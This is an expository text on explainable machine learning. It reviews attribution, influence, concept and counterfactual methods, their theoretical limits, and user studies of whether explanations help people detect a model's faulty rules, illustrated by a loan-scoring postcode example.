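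A meaningless set of pictures also produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In their tests, the concept "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras, as expected.

TCAV describes a whole class of pictures, so it is more useful for finding a rule than a map of a single picture. But the score counts only the direction of each effect, so a concept with a tiny influence on every picture can score as high as one with a large influence. The user also has to think of the concept to test, so a bank that never suspects its model of using the district will not test for it.

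Another approach traces a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would have changed if one training record had been missing. Retraining the model without each of 100,000 records in turn would take far too long, so they estimate the effect with

influence of record z on test case t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

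L is the model's error on a case, and ∇L shows how that error changes with the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the error over the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. Dividing the influence by −n, where n is the number of training records, estimates how much the error on t would change if z were removed. The output is a ranking of the training records. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a version in which a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the record.

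The formula assumes a smooth error surface with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. Koh and Liang checked their estimates on handwritten digits by removing influential images one at a time and retraining. The estimates closely matched the retraining results for logistic regression, and Koh and Liang also found them useful for a neural network.

For the refused applicant, the ranking might list borrowers from the district who fell behind after the employer closed. This would help the bank see where the deduction came from, which a feature attribution cannot show. However, the deduction comes from hundreds of records, and removing any one would hardly change it, so each might have a small score even if together they explain the refusal.

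### Counterfactual explanations

The methods described so far try to explain the decision the model made. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest telling people what would have led to a different one. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. A program takes the applicant's case and the outcome she wants, then searches for a changed case, as close as possible to the real one, that gets this outcome. The explanation is the difference between the two cases.

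Wachter and colleagues draw on Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted for their tracking condition. They stress that a counterfactual describes only what a belief or score depends on, and that this dependence may have no basis in reality. For example, someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn could correctly say that they would not have trusted a Leo, but that would not be a reason to trust Capricorns.

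A counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the changed case. It is also very incomplete. In the two-feature model, the refused applicant would get the loan with low debts (660) or with an address elsewhere (620). The counterfactual about debts gives her recourse, meaning something she can do to get a better decision. If the bank tells her only that one, she may pay off her debts and get the loan without learning about the postcode deduction, which still applies to her neighbours.

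Wachter and colleagues propose using counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result in future. The statement about the postcode would help the applicant contest the decision, but it would be poor advice unless she were willing to move. They therefore recommend often giving people several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what they can change. Any advice also applies only to the current model. If the bank retrains it while the applicant is paying off her debts, the bank may still refuse her.

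### Attributions and the effects of a change

Someone who wants to change a rule needs to know how the output would respond if an input were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can rely on SHAP or integrated gradients for this. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline:

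Σ φj = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A feature attribution method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, as a simple GAM does, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. But they describe a comparison with the baseline, which can be quite different from the effect of a change. This is easiest to see in a model with one feature, where completeness leaves only one possible attribution.

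Suppose f(x) = x, and the baseline values are 0 and 2, equally likely. The average baseline output is 1. At x = 1 the output is also 1, so the attribution to x is zero. A user might conclude that x doesn't matter, although every increase in x raises the output.

Suppose f(0) = 0, f(1) = 5 and f(2) = 3, and the baseline is 0. At x = 2 the attribution is 3 − 0 = +3. A user might conclude that raising x increases the output, although raising x from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 5 to 3.

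In the second example, the attribution depends only on the outputs at 0 and 2. The function could rise, fall or stay flat around 2, and the attribution would still be +3. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, there is a model that has both.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way farther from it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and these methods describe a linear model's response correctly.

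To see what the theorem means in practice, imagine an auditor who uses attributions to flag models in which extra income would lower an applicant's score. Sensitivity is the probability of flagging a model that has this fault, and specificity is the probability of passing a model that doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the auditor might meet. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

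An auditor who uses the attributions cannot guarantee a better result than one who ignores them and flags 90% of models at random, which gives a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1.

Because worst cases may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For one simple family of curves, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For a sample of cases, they asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying the feature and rerunning the network.

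SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

The image results are the least troubling, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and few people want to know about a single pixel. The theorem also doesn't show that SHAP's calculation is wrong. In the loan example, the −15 is correct as a comparison between the applicant and the average. But people read attributions as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite clinical trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's results.

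The proof applies only to features with more than a few possible values, so it does not cover a yes-or-no feature such as living in the district. The loan example shows that SHAP can also misstate the effect of such a feature. It gave the postcode 15 points, or 3 with a different comparison group, when a change of address would have made a difference of 40.

### Saliency maps from networks that have learned nothing

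A more basic doubt about saliency maps is whether they depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the learned weights of Inception v3, an image-recognition network, with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. After each step they redrew the saliency maps. A map that explains why the network recognised a bird should change a great deal once the network can no longer recognise anything.

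Another test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the labels but were no more accurate than chance on new pictures. A map that reflects the relationship between pictures and their correct labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on those correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from the network's last convolutional layer to highlight regions of a picture. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. People may have found these maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

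With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost as soon as the first layers were randomized, but the bird stayed visible. The method multiplies the slopes by the picture, so the picture's shape shows in the map whatever the slopes are. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a map from a randomized network for a genuine explanation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of these tests to networks that locate objects in a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the random-weights test on its own model's maps, which changed considerably, as they should. However, the tests can only rule methods out. Plain gradients pass them but were no better than guessing on images in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. A developer can also manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide a model's objectionable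 rule.

### When two methods disagree

Different methods can also explain the same prediction in conflicting ways, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a bank sets one mortgage limit based on income and another based on property value, and lends up to the lower of the two. An applicant's limits are £100,000 for income and £300,000 for property, and the baseline is zero for both.

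Integrated gradients attributes the whole £100,000 to income, because the income limit is the lower one all the way along the line from the baseline. The Shapley calculation behind SHAP attributes £50,000 to each limit. It averages over the two orders in which the limits can be raised from zero. Raising the first limit has no effect while the other is still zero, so in each order the calculation attributes the full £100,000 to the limit raised second.

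The first answer would be more useful to an applicant who wants a larger mortgage, since a more valuable property would not help her. The second seems a fairer account of how she qualified for £100,000, because she needed both limits to be above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

SHAP and integrated gradients each have a proof of uniqueness, but the proofs do not establish which method to use. SHAP is the only additive method with the three properties that Lundberg and Lee chose. Integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path from the baseline and always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs for integrated gradients fix the kind of attribution and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions. A bank could therefore pick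 whichever method gave the postcode less weight and cite that method's uniqueness proof to justify the choice.

### Asking the model a defined question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to find out. This can take only a few queries. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. Under their formula, n random queries will detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or about 92% for five queries, and will never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows quickly when features may act together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

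The bank could test the postcode with one extra query per applicant. It would take last year's 10,000 applications, switch each address from inside the district to outside it or the reverse, and score them all again. With the two-feature model, the switch would change the score by 40 points for everyone with high debts and not at all for anyone else. The bank would have found the model's rule without looking inside the model.

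The main limit of this test is that somebody must suspect the postcode before running it. Changing only the address will not reveal whether the model also takes points off for the applicant's bank branch. Some of the altered applications may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's scores for them may mean little.

Post-hoc methods are more useful as a source of suspicions that people can test. LIME gave the researchers a word, "Posting", to look up in the training data, though it did not prove that the newsgroup classifier depended on that word. The methods can also be reliable when the question is narrow, fixed in advance and suited to the calculation. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. If the bank wants to know how an applicant's score came to differ from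 the average, SHAP is a reasonable way to divide the difference among the applicant's features.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) turn this into an evaluation method in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They ask researchers to specify the decision that an explanation should improve, the possible states of the world, and the value of each action in each state. For the bank, the decision might be whether to retrain the model, and the unknown state would be whether scores depend on the postcode.

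Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has both and knows how they relate to the true state. Its value lies in helping real people use information they would otherwise miss. In the paper's example with hospital data, similar past cases carried more information for the decision than LIME or SHAP did, though none carried nearly as much as the patients' full data.

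There is some evidence that post-hoc explanations contain more information than people get from them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, planted spurious signals in pictures of simple shapes. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from, and tested the classifier on networks it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

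| Planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 80% | 74% |

These figures are compatible with the impossibility theorem, which allows for better results when a user knows more about the models. The classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 similarly trained networks, each correctly labelled as relying on the signal or not. Someone inspecting a single loan model has no comparable set of examples to learn from. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain the information in a form that human users cannot see.

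## Whether people notice a bad rule when it is explained

Even a faithful explanation gives people no control over a rule unless a reader notices the rule. Researchers can test whether people notice by giving them a system with a known fault, explaining its outputs to some of them, and seeing who objects. They usually have to create the fault themselves, because nobody knows for certain which rules an ordinary opaque model has learned.

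Most experiments measure only how often people accept wrong answers, so they are indirect evidence about whether people notice bad rules. A loan officer may be sure that the bank was wrong to refuse an applicant without suspecting that the applicant's postcode caused the refusal.

### Networks with a planted fault

Suppose an engineer receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and has to decide whether a hospital should use it. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag the hospital prints on some images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ask whether post-hoc explanations would alert her to this. The case is realistic. They cite a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner.

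The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a spurious signal to the training pictures of one class. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. For other networks, the signal was vertical stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added the tag to untagged pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many it then assigned to the pre-puberty class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% changed. For comparison, they trained normal networks, where adding a signal changed fewer than 10% of the answers. They then compared explanations in three ways.

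- The known-signal measure compares a faulty network's explanation of a tagged picture with the ideal explanation, which would highlight only the tag. A high score means that a user who is looking for the tag should be able to see it.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a faulty network's explanations of untagged pictures with those of a normal network. A high score means that a user who looks only at untagged pictures has little to alert her.
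- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for tagged pictures. A high score means that a normal network may look faulty.

For saliency maps, the scores measure visual similarity. Unrelated pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the average scores for the tag in hand X-rays:

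| Saliency map | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Someone who knows about the tag and picks a tagged picture has a good chance of seeing the tag highlighted in the map. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it. Guided Backpropagation had both the best known-signal score and the worst false-alarm score, which fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

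The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown signal, but on their scale a score below 0.4 means weak similarity. Three of the methods scored below that, so their maps for the faulty network did differ from those for the normal one. The engineer, however, has no normal network to compare with. Even if she had one, a difference between two maps of an untagged hand would not lead her to the tag, because the tag isn't in the picture.

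Every saliency method did poorly at detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. TCAV, which measures a network's response to a concept the user chooses, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested only ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV's results for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. Influence functions rank training pictures by their effect on a prediction. They put more tagged pictures near the top for a faulty network than for a normal one, but only if the researchers asked about a tagged picture.

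In every successful case, somebody already had a hypothesis. To find the tag with a saliency map, the engineer has to choose a tagged picture and request the map for the class that the tag predicts. With TCAV, she has to collect examples of tags. If 1% of the X-rays have a tag and she examines 20 at random, there is an 82% chance that she never sees one. If she does see one, she still has to realise that the highlighted letters matter and are not just noise in the map.

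This helps reconcile some conflicting results. Explanations did reveal spurious signals in some earlier tests, but the testers often knew about those signals in advance. In other studies, practitioners struggled to find such signals. Adebayo and colleagues count among these studies an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who varied how interpretable a model was.

### What users did with the explanations

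A similarity score can't show what a person would make of a map, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants assessed networks that identified dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers randomly chose some participants to learn about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. They showed participants one of three kinds of explanation or only the network's predictions. The median ratings were:

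| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and had TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who did not already know about the signal.

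That is a fair conclusion about stopping a faulty network, but the explanations did have some effect. Among participants who knew nothing about the signals, the faulty network's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any type of explanation, a statistically significant difference. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network's median was still 4, so these participants were probably responding to something about the fault. With influential examples, the normal network's median was also 3, which looks more like general doubt.

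A rating of 3 might lead a cautious hospital to investigate, but the hospital would not know from the rating what to look for. The medians are also rough. Without explanations, participants who knew about the signals rated the faulty network higher than the normal one, and their knowledge is unlikely to explain why.

### Clinicians with a biased model

The participants lost nothing by recommending a bad dog classifier, and few of them were likely to be experts on dogs. Clinicians have professional knowledge they can use to question a model when making a diagnosis. Between April 2022 and January 2023, researchers ran a randomised trial with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Regulators had recently called for explanations as a protection against model errors, and the trial tested whether explanations provided that protection.

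The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A randomly chosen 226 of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

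Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the model's predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore cannot rule out a substantial benefit, since a gain of 7.2 points would make up well over half of the lost accuracy. Even then, the clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without any AI.

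The trial measured diagnoses, so it can't show how many clinicians recognised the bias. Some may have noticed something odd and still let the prediction influence them. They also had little chance to find a rule, because a rule is a pattern across cases and each clinician saw only three biased predictions. A doctor who used the same model every day for a year might notice more, or might get used to it.

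### How much people learn from a faithful explanation

The clinicians may have done poorly because the explanations were not faithful. With a real model, researchers can only estimate how closely an explanation matches what the model does. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented both the AI system and its explanations, so they could set faithfulness (which they call correctness) exactly.

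In the study, 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree saw a series of wandering curves. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined whether the supposed AI called it Class A or Class B. This feature covered 15% of the curve, and random ups and downs of a similar size made it hard to find. A heatmap, like those from feature attribution methods, highlighted the part the AI had used. It did not show whether that part was a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule by looking at the curve underneath.

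For one group, the heatmap covered the correct part of the curve. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways until it overlapped that part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one. They then took a forward simulation test, predicting its answers for 20 more curves without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

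| Faithfulness | Average correct predictions | Participants who stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did significantly worse with heatmaps that were 70% faithful than with fully faithful ones, and little worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which hardly anyone learns to predict the AI. No participant in the two lowest groups got more than 75% right. Every group saw heatmaps, so the results can't show whether the poor ones misled people or failed to help them.

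In the top row, which matters most for control over rules, the AI followed one simple rule and the explanations were perfect, yet 37 of 51 people could not state the rule. Even among the 23 people in this group who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, only 12 stated the right rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have known more than they could put into words. But a loan officer who can predict the model's refusals and can't name the postcode as the reason could not ask a developer to remove it.

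Participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to guesses. Loan officers surveyed by their bank might therefore say they understood the model when they did not.

The experiment does not directly test whether people notice a bad rule, because the simulated AI was never wrong. The task was also deliberately abstract. Nobody has relevant experience of random curves, whereas a loan officer knows what a postcode is and may know that the district has changed. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's accuracy separately from the faithfulness of its explanations, which would show whether people object when an explanation correctly reveals flawed reasoning.

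### Unread and persuasive explanations

Some people miss a rule because they never read the explanation of it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that students at risk could get extra help. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw which facts about the student had counted for or against it.

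In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw it, 87% did not follow the instruction, although they had passed an ordinary attention check. The researchers acknowledge that they hid the instruction too well. They had also placed it in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed.

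The timings support the idea that people look less closely when they see no reason for doubt. On average, all 283 participants in the analysis took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This makes bias harder to find, because a loan officer who distrusts people from the district will tend to agree with the model's refusals there, and so has the least reason to read the line about the postcode.

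The explanations did little to help participants judge when to switch to the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read an explanation in full sentences switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These subgroup comparisons are descriptive, but they suggest that the novices found the text persuasive without using it to judge the answer.

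The format of the explanation seems to have mattered more than its content. Text, bar charts and coloured highlighting all gave the same kind of information about which facts mattered, but only text and bar charts made participants significantly more likely to switch from their first choice than no explanation did. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones, while the AI alone was right in 73% of cases.

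Overreliance means following a system's output even when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice. An explanation can make overreliance worse by giving people a reason to agree. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made participants more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate.

People can also become less demanding about evidence while their accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with an explanation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

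Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates two things that affect a person's answers. Sensitivity is the ability to tell real themes from false ones, and the criterion is how much evidence a person needs before answering yes:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that the person accepts, and F is the share of false themes they accept. Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 84% of the real themes and 16% of the false ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. If their criterion fell by 0.34 and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would accept 91% of the real themes and 25% of the false ones.

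Benk and Miller found that the criterion was 0.34 lower among people given explained recommendations than among people without AI, and 0.19 lower among people given recommendations alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Both figures are comparisons with having no AI, so they don't prove that the explanation itself lowered the criterion. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. The participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about doctors or loan officers.

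Making people think before they see the AI's answer can reduce overreliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, including one that required them to make their own choice first. These designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, though participants liked them less. But Spillner and colleagues found that participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, and they ask whether this could lead people to reject good advice.

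Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. In the word experiment, one group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation from the AI. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation. At that rate, a loan officer with forty files would need about 13 extra minutes, which a bank could probably accept for important decisions.

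### Decisions that improved with explanations

Some experiments have had better results. In one of two earlier studies that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when LIME heatmaps highlighted words in the review, and by 8 points when they saw similar reviews as examples.

However, it also rose by 7 points with heatmaps that highlighted words at random. The confidence intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from seeing what the model used. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or follow the AI more often. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can improve decisions, but little evidence that people learned the model's rules.

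In the other study, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than two points. Guo and colleagues point out that people were already using most of the information in these explanations. By contrast, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without help, which left far more room for improvement.

This fits their proof that explanations of this kind add no new information about the case. If a loan officer already weighs income and debts well, a chart of their importance will do little to improve the decision. The officer could still learn something about the model from the chart, but only if the officer is asking about the model.

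Explanations may also help when they make an answer easy to check. Baer and colleagues acknowledge several studies in which explanations reduced overreliance or improved decisions. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. If a program flags two invoices as duplicates and highlights their matching numbers, a clerk can compare the numbers in seconds. But a loan officer who reads that the postcode lowered an applicant's score by 15 points can't check in the same way whether the applicant will repay.

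Guo and colleagues reject the view that explanations always have to be verifiable. For example, learning that a model is unreliable might lead an officer to use what she knows about the applicant better, even though it doesn't let her verify any particular answer. Both views are plausible for individual decisions, but neither requires the officer to discover a rule.

### Warning people about bias directly

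If people can't find a bias in an explanation, a system could disclose it directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans, half Black and half white, who decided whether to grant parole. The study used real criminal records and added matching versions of each person with a different race or sex, so that no group had a worse record than another.

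Every participant made decisions without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, which racial group the bias harmed, and how much each feature contributed to the bias. No real AI produced the recommendations or the charts. The researchers made the recommendations right and wrong equally often, and generated the charted bias from random numbers. The experiment therefore tests how people react to a warning about bias, not whether they can detect bias themselves.

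The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with recommendations and warnings. Gaps between men and women also shrank, although the charts dealt only with race. Daish and colleagues conclude that the warnings made decisions fairer, mainly compared with people deciding alone. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

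This comparison is flawed because participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition: eight alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with warnings. The researchers averaged the size of each gap and ignored its direction, so chance errors could not cancel out, and these errors are larger when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person with a 60% chance of being right about anyone would, on average, show a gap of about 27 points by luck alone after judging four people from each racial group. The gap would be about 19 points with eight people from each group and about 14 points with 16.

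These figures are very close to the gaps in the experiment. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. But this calculation suggests that this difference could account for most or all of the apparent improvement. The warnings may still have worked, but a study with the same number of decisions in every condition would be a much better test.

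The warnings also made participants' parole denials more accurate. On average, 63% of a participant's denials were correct with the warnings, compared with 45% when participants decided alone, but these percentages are unstable because each person made only eight decisions and denied parole in a few of them. The warnings did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and they lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. When the researchers checked whether participants had understood the charts, 65% of the answers about the amount of bias were correct, as were 60% of those about its direction.

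A warning has a clear advantage over an ordinary explanation because it gives users a specific bias to look for, which the users of the dog classifier didn't have. But someone has to discover the bias before a system can warn people about it. Once the bank knew about the bias, it could report it directly to the developers instead of relying on each loan officer to react to a chart.

### How often researchers test people

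Guo and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions that people made with AI assistance. This agrees with the trial of clinicians, but experiments on explanations vary widely in their tasks and participants, so an average can hide benefits in some tasks, such as spotting fake reviews.

Many researchers develop explanation methods without testing them on their intended users. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a review of studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The reviewers searched five databases, using terms that included words for doctors and for surveys or questionnaires. They still had to exclude 90 papers after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They kept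 51, the earliest from 2019.

Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence "methodologically fragile". They consider any study with fewer than ten clinicians to have a high risk of bias, however well designed, because a few people's opinions could determine the result. Attribution methods, such as heatmaps, more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used examples or concepts were associated with improvements in both.

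## Deciding that a rule is wrong

A loan officer can learn from an explanation that an applicant's postcode took 40 points off her score, but not whether the bank should stop using postcodes. An explanation gives the considerations behind a decision, while a justification shows that they were good ones. Robbins gives the example of a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking more balanced. This explains the move but doesn't justify it, even if it happens to be the best move available. Similarly, if the bank refuses an applicant because of her postcode and she would have defaulted, the refusal is correct even though the rule might be wrong.

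Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most explainability research aims to let people assess whether a decision is justified. The methods provide a description, and the person reading it has to judge whether the decision is justified.

### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish several obstacles to assessing a rule. A company may keep the rule secret, or only a specialist may be able to read it, but both problems are much older than machine learning. They consider two others more distinctive of machine learning. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them. A rule is nonintuitive if people can read it but can't think of a sensible reason why it should hold.

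The legal scholar Pauline Kim gives the example of a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could read a rule based on this finding in seconds and still not know whether installing a browser is a sign of initiative or the pattern is a coincidence.

Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations both address inscrutability by describing a model's rules, but they don't explain why those are the rules. Selbst and Barocas argue that people fill this gap with intuition, usually without acknowledging it. Intuition worked for the asthma rule because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. If the model had linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer instead, even an expert might have had no grounds for accepting or rejecting the link.

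Intuition can also make people too confident. Selbst and Barocas discuss the classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. While writing, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow. Either version would have made an equally convincing story, and they had to look up which was correct.

Restricting models to causal relationships would not remove the problem. A person's behavior may depend on mood, sleep, food and many other things, so a true causal account of it can be as strange as any correlation.

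### Discoveries and errors

Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people have missed, so a surprising rule may be a discovery. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not tell from the explanation whether this was a good reason. Researchers would have to test whether the eye colour indicates the disease.

Testing whether a rule is wrong takes more than extra records from the same source. The asthma rule would have passed a test on records the researchers had held back from training, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same intensive care. To find the problem, someone has to know how the records came about or compare hospitals that treat patients differently.

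The bank has a similar difficulty with the postcode. Data from its old loans will keep supporting the deduction. Only recent loans to people in the district can show whether it has recovered, and the bank has few of these because it refuses so many applicants who live there.

People often have to decide what to do with a strange rule before anyone has tested it, and Selbst and Barocas find opposite policies for this in the literature. Computer scientists tend to remove rules that are obviously wrong and leave the others. Kim, James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, who write about discrimination law, would reject a model that disadvantages a protected group unless someone can explain why its features are relevant.

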